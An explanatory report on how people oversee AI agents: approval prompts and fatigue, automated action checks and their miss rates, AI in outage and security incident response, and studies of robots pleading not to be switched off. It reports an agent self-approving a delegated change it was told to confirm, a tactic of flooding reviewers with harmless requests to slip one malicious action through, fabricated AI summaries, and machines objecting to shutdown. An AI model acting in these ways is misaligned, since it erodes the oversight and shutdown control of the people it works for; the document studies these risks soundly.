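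The question's wording is also a problem. To answer yes, people had to judge for themselves that their mental fatigue "results from" excessive use or oversight of AI. The question also covered any such fatigue they had ever had, so a yes could mean one bad afternoon with a chatbot or fatigue every day.

The survey also found that workers who used AI to take over routine tasks reported less burnout, although not necessarily less mental fatigue. This suggests that the effect depends on how people use AI. An engineer supervising an agent during an outage is using it in the way that workers found most tiring.

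The survey asked people how they felt, while the Swedish study recorded what people decided, so both could be right. Andersson and colleagues question whether tiredness changes decisions as much, or as soon, as the idea of decision fatigue implies, but they do not dispute that long work is tiring. A manager might reasonably want to prevent exhaustion for its own sake.

### Long shifts and repeated requests

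Suppose the payment service fails in the last hour of an engineer's shift. The manager has little reason to assume that a day of decisions has made the engineer unfit to handle it, because neither nurse study found a clear effect of the hours already worked. Bringing in someone fresh would also take time, since the newcomer would have to learn what has happened so far. But the Swedish shift comparison took place in the afternoon, so it can't rule out effects of lack of sleep on an engineer who has been up all night.

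Fatigue may also affect emergency decisions less than others. *Intensive care physicians' experiences of decision fatigue* (Schiessl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 German doctors about which decisions suffered when they were worn out. The doctors said they could still handle emergencies, because they had to act and could follow well-practised routines. They were more likely to put off laborious work that could wait, such as a bedside procedure. These are the doctors' own impressions, and engineers facing an unfamiliar outage have no such routine to follow. If the doctors are right, fatigue could do harm before an emergency begins, such as when an engineer near the end of a shift leaves a slowly growing backlog for the next person to investigate. Regular breaks on quiet days are a sensible precaution, though the evidence that they improve decisions is mixed.

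None of these studies measured whether a run of small AI requests makes the next important decision worse. An AI agent can ask for four approvals in a minute, whereas the Swedish nurses took about four calls an hour. The requests are also much smaller decisions than a medical assessment. Small requests may still be harmful, since some of the intensive care doctors found a stream of trivial questions, such as whether a patient could have a sip of water, more draining than a few serious ones.

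A manager has reason to want fewer requests even if people don't decide worse after many decisions, because twenty requests at six seconds each take two of the engineer's ten minutes. And if the engineer reads the twentieth request less carefully than the first, it may be because they learned from the first nineteen that the answer is always yes, not because they are tired.

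## Why do people approve an AI agent's requests without checking them?

An *approval prompt* is an AI agent's request for permission to take an action. *Approval fatigue* is the tendency to approve repeated prompts without examining them, and it can occur in people who aren't tired. Nearly all the evidence comes from people who used agents without an emergency or a deadline, so it applies only indirectly to the engineer with the failing payment service.

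### From fixing the problem to reviewing the fix

Suppose the engineer hands the payment failure to an AI agent. The agent reads the logs, decides to restart a service, and waits for the engineer to approve or refuse the command. In March 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). In August, most subscribers' new sessions switched to having a separate AI system review the agent's actions before they run, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users can still choose to approve actions themselves. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can act freely inside a *sandbox*, a restricted part of the computer, but may need permission to act outside it. Users can approve an action once or approve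 that type of action for the whole session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

Reviewing an agent's request properly takes some work. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists five questions to answer before approving a command. Which files, account or machine does it affect? Is its target exact, or a broad pattern that could match too much? Can the user undo it? Could it reveal a password? Would a read-only command give the same information? An engineer who knows the system might answer all five in a few seconds for a simple restart, but a long command that changes settings on several machines could take a minute or more. Careful reading takes the engineer's attention and also delays the repair, because the agent has to wait.

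Each prompt makes the engineer stop fixing the outage and review the agent's fix instead. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about this. One called reading and approving each request "exhausting". Another said it defeated the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

### One dangerous command per session

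Before making that switch, Anthropic tested how well people review these prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, which blocked 937, or 89%. The published totals imply the following split:

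| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and the check, the testers would have refused only six commands beyond the 937 that the check refused. The testers might have done better if the check had sent them only a few doubtful commands, but the study did not test that.

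Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. The comparison would be fair if the researchers had randomised when the command appeared, but Anthropic says only that it came "partway through each session". If it appeared after a set time, for example, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts would mostly have been those who approved prompts fastest, who might have missed it even without fatigue. The automated check blocked about the same share of dangerous commands early and late, which makes it less likely that the later ones were harder to recognise.

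Even if repetition caused the whole decline, it would explain only a small part of the failure. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on, when they had seen few prompts. They may have already had the habit of clicking "approve", or had little reason to read carefully.

The second possibility is serious because the testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk. A developer whose own files were in danger might have looked harder. Anthropic also had a product to justify, since it published the result while making the automated check the default for most subscribers. It does not report how often testers refused harmless commands. The article calls them "professional testers", but its chart, as described by Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, labels them "paid developers". The difference matters because a developer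 is more likely to recognize a dangerous command.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real projects. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose how to handle approvals, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Still, the figures suggest that manual approval isn't reliable even when users have something to lose.

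The check's 89% applies to commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped its instructions, the check missed 17%, and Anthropic warned that it was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on critical systems. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, used requests that were deliberately unclear about how far the agent could go. It found a significantly higher miss rate, largely because the agent could do damage through file edits that the check did not examine. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems, which include the engineer's repair.

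### What approval rates reveal

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. A perfectly careful person might approve even more, so the high rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 would have interrupted the user for approval, and OpenAI's own automated reviewer denied seven. If the reviewer was about right, 99% of the prompts should have been approved. The reviewer does miss some bad actions, though. It caught 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went too far.

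Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything. A plan usually covers a whole task in ordinary language, and people can reject it for reasons other than danger. Plans are probably also wrong more often than single commands are harmful. The gap between 39% and the 3% rejection rate for commands therefore shows that users treat the two differently, but not how many of the approved commands they read.

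Surveys address this more directly, though people may overstate how careful they are. In a follow-up survey, Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Reviewing the code would not reveal every action an agent took, because it can delete a file or read a password without leaving a trace in the finished program.

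Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts off, and about half of the tool's active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without approval.

### Habit, rarity, a reasonable bet, or a bad prompt

Habituation is the most familiar explanation, and 34% of the practitioners in Salerno's survey said they had become less careful over time.

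*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

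Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains this pattern, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved, which could explain the drop in comments because better code gives reviewers less to comment on. Reviewing finished code is also a slower and more deliberate task than answering a prompt.

People become habituated to prompts only through repetition, but if harmful requests are rare, people could be careless from the first prompt. Someone who expects every request to be harmless has little reason to look for a problem. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people in nearly the opposite situation, where problematic requests were common. In one part of the experiment, 34 people with no software background supervised a simulated assistant and approved or refused each of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such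 as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

These participants refused 59.6% of the unwanted actions and approved 94% of the necessary ones, spending about eight seconds on each prompt. Of their 96 mistaken approvals, 30 were for a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which would be an understandable mistake.

 Another 23 were for cheap travel extras, insurance for $12 and the lounge pass for $25.

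Rarity is only one possible reason Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants also read plain descriptions of each action instead of commands, responded to only 18 prompts, and had just answered questions about what they would want an assistant to do. The experiment shows that people can review requests quickly and fairly well under good conditions.

Approving without reading can also be reasonable. In a hypothetical case where a careful check takes 30 seconds longer than a click and one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, finding each dangerous command takes more than eight hours of checking on average. Clicking through is sensible if that command would destroy an hour's work, but not if it would delete a live customer database. Anthropic's testers had nothing to lose, so they had even less reason to check.

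Some developers seem to know the risk and accept it. In Wu's survey, 70% of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how much and how long people had used agents. Accepting the risk is harder to justify for the 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, they reported approving without close review more often than other developers did.

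Experienced users may also be replacing step-by-step approval with monitoring. New users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users grant it more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Watching the work and stepping in can be better than approving every step if any damage happens slowly enough for the user to stop it.

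People may also approve a request because the prompt doesn't show what it would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but didn't make clear how it would affect the files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. In another 80 reports, actions ran automatically because users had turned approvals off. Trębacz and colleagues also list lack of expertise, alongside fatigue, as a reason people approve commands they don't fully understand.

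Better wording would help people who misunderstand the prompt, but not those who never read it. If the commands were as clearly dangerous as Anthropic says, most of its testers probably didn't read the prompts. They missed a large share of the dangerous commands early in the session, which fits the rarity of such commands, low stakes or an old habit of approving requests better than it fits fatigue from the session.

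### When asking more often makes oversight worse

A cautious company might respond by making its agents ask for approval of more actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns of oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to show how extra requests could make a system less safe.

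In the simulation, a filter scores the risk of each action and either lets it run or sends it to a person. The person's reliability is the chance that they catch a dangerous request:

*Reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))*

Here ℓ is the number of requests the person has reviewed, and C is their capacity, the number they can review before their attention starts to slip. If C is 50, the person catches every dangerous request up to the 50th. Their reliability then falls by two percentage points per request. It reaches 60% at the 70th request and 20% at the 90th, then stays at 20%.

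If the filter asks too rarely, it lets dangerous actions run without review. If it asks too often, harmless requests use up the person's capacity before a dangerous one arrives. Turan ran the model on 125 sample actions and compared the best rate of asking with asking about everything:

| Capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when asking about everything |
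|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the person can check 25 requests and the filter sends them 88% of harmless actions for approval, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If the filter sends only 26%, the person catches the malicious action until the attacker adds roughly 100 harmless ones.

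Turan acknowledges not studying real reviewers. Turan assumed that a reviewer becomes less reliable with each request past their capacity, and the disadvantage of asking about everything follows from that assumption. The best rates in the table are a poor guide for everyday use because Turan had labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or a block. By contrast, the automated reviewer in OpenAI's snapshot denied about one request in a hundred.

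The model probably overestimates how much people catch when they have just started. In the model, they catch everything, but Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in their sessions, less than the 20% the model uses for an exhausted reviewer. If real operators behave like those testers, sending them fewer prompts will help little unless it also gets them to read the first one.

A company could test whether its reviewers check an agent's proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting incorrect proposals, blocking them before they take effect, and recording whether reviewers notice. If approvals turn out to be a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the company's policy states.

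### Two hundred prompts a day

Suppose an agent sends an engineer 200 prompts a day and the engineer spends ten seconds on each. That takes about 33 minutes, not counting the time to get back to other work. Ten seconds is probably too short to answer the handbook's five questions about an unfamiliar command.

If the engineer starts each day fresh, Turan's formula with a capacity of 50 gives an average reliability of about 48% over the 200 prompts. The engineer therefore has slightly less than an even chance of catching a dangerous command that could come at any point in the day.

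If a filter cut the number of prompts to 50, the engineer could spend 40 seconds on each in the same 33 minutes. In the model, the engineer would then catch the dangerous command whenever it appeared, but the filter might let it run without asking. The shorter list is safer if the filter sends the dangerous command to the engineer more than 48% of the time. A real engineer would miss some dangerous commands even with 40 seconds for each prompt, so the filter would have to send them more often than that unless the extra time made the engineer much more careful.

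The engineer handling the payment failure has much less time. If five of the ten minutes can go to approvals, the engineer can review 30 prompts at ten seconds each, or seven at 40 seconds. Reading each prompt also delays the agent's repair. The engineer therefore has a stronger reason than any of the developers in these surveys to approve commands without reading them, and a wrong command could do more harm.

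## Does AI help or hinder engineers during an outage or a security breach?

*Incident response* is the work of diagnosing and ending an outage, security breach or similar emergency. Companies already use AI for it, so some of the evidence comes from real emergencies like the payment failure. The evidence suggests that AI saves engineers' attention when it gathers information, and uses up their attention when it names the wrong cause or makes an unexpected change. But much of this evidence comes from companies describing their own products, and hardly any of it compares similar incidents with and without AI.

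### Sorting the alarms

An incident usually begins with an automatic alarm. Someone then has to decide whether the problem is real, how serious it is and who should deal with it.

An AI agent can start investigating an alarm before the engineer does. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a 2026 talk about keeping Anthropic's Claude models running, Alex Palcuie recommends passing each alarm straight to the agent. By the time the engineer reaches a computer, five or ten minutes later, the agent has compared regions, error types and last week's traffic. This takes almost no time away from the engineer, who could not have worked on the problem during those minutes.

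*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes a similar case from the team behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. An alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because responses from an AI model were stalling. An agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, narrowing the cause to a software bug or a capacity problem and leaving the engineer on call to decide what to do. The engineer read it and typed one sentence in reply. Somarouthu works on Kiro, and the team did not compare the agent with an engineer working alone. The result is impressive for the middle of the night, but the diagnosis would have come too late for the payment failure, where the queue fills up after ten minutes.

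Security teams have a different problem because most of their alarms are harmless. The strongest test of AI in this work is a randomised trial that Microsoft ran on its own product. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 professional analysts sorted emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Analysts with the AI agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it. They found 3.1 times as many when the agent was less accurate and a higher share of the emails were malicious. Most of the gain came from removing emails from the queue when the agent judged them harmless.

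Bono also changed some verdicts so that the agent called malicious emails harmless. Analysts who saw these verdicts missed 46% of those emails, compared with 17% for analysts without the agent. Bono concludes that people add little by reviewing emails the agent has cleared, so the product should hide them. Hiding them saves time, but then nobody catches the agent's misses, and the analysts in the trial still caught 54% of them.

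The danger of hiding alarms depends on how often the AI is wrong. In test runs for *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model closed about 90% of false alarms, but it also closed between a third and a half of the alerts that showed part of an attack. An alert the model closes takes none of the analyst's attention at first, but it may take a great deal later if the attack was real.

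Analysts can use an AI's research without accepting its verdict. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an assistant that looked up evidence and drafted reports for a university's security team, and studied 108 alerts that six analysts handled with it. Analysts used at least part of the draft text for 91% of alerts but agreed with the assistant's verdict for only 67%. The assistant called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same network pattern, which is ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the assistant had no tool that could provide this information.

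At first the analysts barely used the assistant, because they could not tell whether its text was accurate, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. They used it much more once it attached screenshots of the original sources. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the assistant saved its heaviest users 30% to 50% of their time. That estimate relies on the analysts' own reports of how long the work takes by hand, which could be far from accurate. In Salter's article, John Allspaw points to a 2025 experiment in which software developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

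### Finding the cause

Diagnosis requires both searching and interpretation, and AI seems much better at searching. Palcuie calls Claude "superhuman" at reading logs. On New Year's Eve in 2025, he asked it about a rise in server errors. Claude traced them to requests with exactly 22 images from about 200 accounts, which belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 created in the same way. It concluded that the errors were a sign of fraud. Palcuie says he would have reported a software bug and never called the fraud team, so reframing the problem helped here.

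*A tale of two incident responses* (2026), from the monitoring software company Grafana Labs, reports a similar success. The company's AI tool investigated an outage in the background while engineers worked on it separately. The cause was a database query that an AI had written and that had passed a thorough review. The tool found the cause in 8 minutes and the engineers found it in 28, which is the basis for the claim that AI was 3.5 times faster. This was a single incident in an article promoting the tool. The tool could have saved the engineers at most 20 minutes, because they would have needed time to read and check its answer.

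Palcuie trusts Claude least with interpretation. Anthropic's servers store some of their calculations so that they don't have to repeat them. If this store fails, the servers have to redo a lot of work, and a graph shows requests doubling just as errors appear. Claude kept mistaking this result of the fault for its cause, concluding that demand had risen and that Anthropic needed more servers. Palcuie had corrected it six or seven times. He could add a note about this fault to its instructions, but he expects it to make the same kind of mistake with other faults. He also worries that a new colleague would accept Claude's explanation immediately.

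Other agents make similar mistakes. *SREGym* (2026), a test in which agents diagnose deliberately broken software, found that they often settled on the first thing that looked wrong and then read later evidence as support for that diagnosis. An engineer who anchors on such an answer is relying on an investigation that ended too early. Agents can also waste time without naming a wrong cause. *AI Agents for Incident Response* (Budichenko, 2026) lists investigations that go too deep into minor alerts, grow too broad or get stuck on meaningless data.

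The best figures on how often an agent finds the right cause of an incident come from Meta. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has assisted with several thousand incidents there. The system identified the exact cause in 45% of the cases that Meta could score, and pointed engineers in a useful direction in 60%. It found the exact cause most often for hardware and network faults (55%) and least often for problems with product experiments (25%).

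Ghosh and colleagues note that when an agent reaches no conclusion, the engineer keeps investigating, whereas a plausible but unsupported answer can send the engineer in the wrong direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct answer saves ten minutes and a wrong one wastes eight. An agent that is right 45% of the time and wrong otherwise saves 4.5 minutes and wastes 4.4 on average, so it is almost useless. If it reached no conclusion in half of the cases it would have got wrong, it would waste only 2.2 minutes on average, for a net saving of 2.3 minutes.

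The AI's speed matters too. Diviner typically took seven minutes to produce a first useful hypothesis and 15 to reach a final conclusion. If the engineer with the payment failure got a hypothesis at minute seven and needed two minutes for the repair, they would have one minute left for checking. Meta now starts some investigations before a problem is serious enough to alert an engineer, which typically makes the results available about half an hour sooner. That would help with faults that grow slowly, but not with sudden ones.

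The engineer also has to read and judge the AI's answer. In Salter's article, Beth Adele Long says that judging an AI's "wall of text" during an incident takes much more effort than judging a short remark from a colleague. Her claim is based on experience rather than measurement, but it is consistent with the reading speeds and problems with trust described earlier.

### Making the repair

The claim that AI can double recovery time comes from *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, the published summary of a talk by J. Paul Reed, an incident manager. The claim appears to rest on one case. A company was moving a service from the programming language Java to Go, and the new version left some data unlabelled. The engineers responding to the problem knew little Go, so they asked an AI to translate the missing code. They didn't ask for tests and struggled to review the result, which caused a second incident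 when they deployed it.

Reed estimates that this made the incident two to three times longer, but he says he can't prove it. The first incident lasted several days, and we don't know how long the same engineers would have taken to write the code themselves. Reed thinks the coordinator would probably have found someone who knew Go if the team had mentioned that it was using AI. The case shows one way AI can lengthen an outage, but not how often this happens. Reed also cites an experiment with nurses in which misleading predictions did more harm than accurate ones did good, but it did not involve outages.

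In another of Reed's cases, a developer told Claude to ask for confirmation before changing some text in a program. Claude gave the job to a second agent and then approved that agent's work itself, which led to an incident. During an outage, an engineer would have to discover a change like this before undoing it.

Long therefore prefers to give AI *read-only access* during incidents, so that it can inspect a system but not change it. She argues that any permission powerful enough to be useful is also likely to be dangerous, and that incidents are confusing enough without an AI rapidly making strange changes. Diviner works this way and leaves every repair to people. Kiro's agent mostly does too, as 96.9% of its actions only read information.

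When an agent has read-only access, the repair has to wait for a person, and for some repairs the wait may not be worth it. Palcuie suggests that if an agent attributes the errors to a recent software update that is easy to reverse, the engineer should reverse it and see whether the errors fall. This tests the diagnosis faster than a long investigation would. It works only if reversing the update is safe, so engineers should know before an outage which updates are easy to reverse.

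### Telling everyone else

During an incident, engineers also have to update managers, customers and the colleagues who take over at the end of a shift. Each update takes time away from the repair, so a good AI-written draft could save engineers attention when they have the least to spare.

The most detailed test of AI drafts took place at Google between July and December 2024. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, to summarize the investigation notes from 50 real security incidents in 2022 and 2023. They then ran experiments on the summaries with 18 of the company's security analysts.

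In 211 comparisons, analysts preferred the original human summary 61% of the time. They said the AI summary omitted important details in 35% of comparisons and contained inaccuracies in 42%. Some errors were serious, such as an invented claim that the company was working with a manufacturer. Analysts said the human summary was less complete than the AI summary in 41% of comparisons, but they reported factual errors in it in only 4%.

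Analysts then edited some of the AI drafts. Two other analysts preferred the edited summaries in 77% of comparisons and the originals in 11%. This comparison doesn't isolate the AI's contribution, because a second person had also worked on the edited versions, in a paid study. Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average, compared with 310 for writing from scratch, but the difference could be due to chance. One analyst said the drafts worked "like a charm" when the facts were right, but took longer than starting from scratch when the AI had made things up.

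These error rates are now out of date, and current models probably do better. Banstola and colleagues, for example, recorded only one clear fabrication in 108 alerts in their 2026 study. But they didn't check every fact, and the task was different, so we can't tell how far the error rate has fallen. The Google analysts were also summarising finished investigations with no deadline. During an outage, an engineer would have less time to spot errors but would know the facts better.

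Palcuie thinks the most straightforward benefit of AI in his work is that it writes notes for the next shift. The next engineer can read one paragraph, with links to the details, instead of 200 to 400 messages. Palcuie is more careful with reports written after an incident, because Claude tends to settle on a single cause. His team tells Claude to mark anything it is unsure about, and nobody treats a report as official until a person has resolved every mark.

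AI can also give engineers more messages to read. Reed describes a chat assistant that joined an incident discussion uninvited to say that two colleagues were away and would be back soon, which someone had just said.

### Do outages end sooner?

The fairest way to measure an AI's effect is to compare how long outages last with and without it. Meta's comparison for its AI tool, Diviner, comes closest to this. In teams that had given Diviner their own diagnostic instructions, the time from detecting an incident to *mitigation* (bringing the harm under control) was about 52% shorter with Diviner's help. In teams that hadn't, it was between zero and 10% shorter.

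The gap between the two kinds of team suggests that local knowledge matters more than having an AI. But Meta did not randomly choose which incidents got help. Engineers may have used Diviner more on certain kinds of fault, and teams that wrote good instructions may also have had better monitoring. Engineers' estimated effort before mitigation fell by only about 15%, so the tool may have shortened the wait for answers more than it reduced the work.

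A team at Amazon Web Services found no clear improvement. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) followed eight engineers and an AI agent through 232 incidents over 17 weeks. The agent typically posted its first comment within 36 seconds. The weekly figures imply that incidents that began with an automatic alarm stayed open for an average of 4.2 days in the first half of the study and 4.7 in the second. The study had no comparison group without the agent, and most of these incidents were evidently less urgent than the payment failure. D'Antonio and Xie say they wish they had measured time to diagnosis, because many other things affect how long an incident stays open.

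The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, reports a larger randomised comparison in security, in which 148 people worked with or without a product from Dropzone AI. Each participant investigated two simulated alerts, one about unauthorised access to stored files and the other about failed logins, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025). Analysts with AI completed investigations 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate. Dropzone AI supported the project, but the alliance says that the company did not influence the findings, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The results are good evidence that AI can speed up an investigation, but participants did not have to stop an attack or repair a system.

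| Source | Setting | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | Real incidents at Meta | With and without the tool, not randomised | About 52% less time to mitigation |
| D'Antonio and Xie | 232 real incidents at Amazon | None | No clear change in time to resolution |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Two simulated alerts, 148 people | With and without AI, randomised | Investigations 45–61% faster |
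| Grafana Labs | One real outage | Tool and engineers working separately | Cause found in 8 minutes instead of 28 |

Vendors' claims about recovery time are harder to use. Grafana Labs' *Leading digital banking platform* says that an unnamed customer cut its recovery time "in some instances by up to ~60%". That figure describes the customer's best cases, so the average may not have changed. *Causely* (2026), a vendor's paper about its own product, acknowledges that the effectiveness of AI agents in this work "has not been rigorously quantified".

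The research lacks a trial that randomly gives engineers AI for some real outages and not for others, then records how long each outage lasts and how many wrong repairs they try. Outages vary so much that a small trial would be misleading. If the middle half of recovery times spanned a fourfold range, a trial would need roughly 120 outages in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in recovery time. The total of about 240 is only slightly more than the eight engineers at Amazon handled in 17 weeks, so a large company could run such a trial. It might be reluctant to withhold a tool it believes in during a serious outage, but it could start with less serious ones or have engineers work through recordings of past incidents.

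### Less practice for the hardest faults

Even a tool that shortens most outages could make some of them worse. *Ironies of Automation*, a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes this problem in factories and other automated plants. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate. In a passage that Inner Airmanship (2018) quotes, Bainbridge calls these "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and notes that designers may have given little thought to supporting them. The tasks often include taking over when the automation fails. Bainbridge (1983) also points out that skills deteriorate when people don't use them, so operators may be out of practice when they have to take over.

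Outage response could be heading the same way. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an engineer who learned at ten one evening that about 44 software tests were not running. The engineer would once have spent an hour on the problem, but instead asked Claude, which linked it to a setting someone had switched on that morning. This saved time but also removed an hour of practice. Palcuie worries that newer engineers will never learn from the easy incidents, and so will be unprepared when Claude can't solve a hard one.

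Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team has 100 outages a year. Eighty are routine and take 15 minutes each, and 20 are hard and take two hours each, for a total of 60 hours. An agent that fixes each routine outage in five minutes cuts the total to about 47 hours. If the engineers then take 40 minutes longer on every hard outage because they are out of practice, the total returns to 60 hours. The average outage is no longer than before, but the hard ones, which probably do the most damage, last a third longer.

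Some companies also want AI to take on more of the hard incidents. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the vendor NeuBird announced a product that puts an agent in charge of the response and calls in people when it needs their judgement. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects such agents to succeed in many cases, but fears that one day they will try to fix a complex fault, make it worse, and involve people only after several failed attempts. The engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had changed, possibly while the agents were still making changes.

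This is a forecast, and none of these sources measures how much skill engineers lose when AI handles routine incidents. Reed recommends practice outages, in which a team deliberately breaks something and then repairs it. A team could use them to check whether its engineers are losing skill. Every few months, the engineers would repair faults of similar difficulty without AI, and the team would record whether they become slower.

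## Can an AI make people hesitate to switch it off?

Suppose an AI agent is repairing a payment service, the failure gets worse, and an engineer decides to stop the agent. If the agent replies with a reason to keep it running, the engineer has another message to read and may hesitate or change their mind. Researchers have studied this kind of reluctance with robots and companion apps. None of the experiments described here included an emergency or made delay harmful, so they show that people can hesitate, but not how much an operator would when time is short.

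### Robots that asked to stay on

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), people played the puzzle game Mastermind for eight minutes with a small talking robot. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot, which gave good or bad suggestions and was either polite or pushy. According to the instructions, switching it off would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter told participants to switch it off, the robot begged them not to, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial.

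All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. They took 34.5 seconds on average if it had been intelligent and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. The robot begged in every group, so the experiment can't show how much the begging itself delayed people. The groups were also small. Only eight people faced the intelligent, agreeable robot, and by a rough calculation their true average could be anywhere from 15 to 54 seconds. Bartneck and colleagues say the results should be treated with "great care".

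In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested whether a robot's objection makes people hesitate to switch it off. In the study, 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a humanoid robot, planning a week and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot then said it was scared and asked them not to do it.

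Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. The data are compatible with an increase of about 13 to 42 percentage points in the share of people who left it on. People who switched the robot off despite the objection waited 10.0 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 seconds when it said nothing. Timing began after the robot finished speaking, so the difference does not include time spent listening.

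Most of the extra delay came from people whose robot had been businesslike before it objected. They waited an average of 14.4 seconds, compared with 6.2 seconds for people whose robot had told jokes and talked about itself. Horstmann and colleagues had expected the friendlier robot to cause more hesitation. They suspect that an emotional outburst from a businesslike machine surprised people, and that they needed time to make sense of it. An agent that repairs servers is also businesslike, so a sudden plea from it might be just as surprising. But waiting times for the businesslike robot varied so much that a few very slow people could have raised the average a lot.

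The 14 people who left the robot on could give more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had a free choice, two wondered whether it would keep interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised. Nobody had ordered them to switch the robot off, although Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* reported that 13 people "refused to comply altogether".

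In a later study, *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) explicitly told 106 people at the start to turn off a robot when they had finished working with it. At the end, the robot asked them not to, and 33% left it on. Everyone heard the request, so we don't know how many would have left the robot on without it, for example because they had forgotten the instruction.

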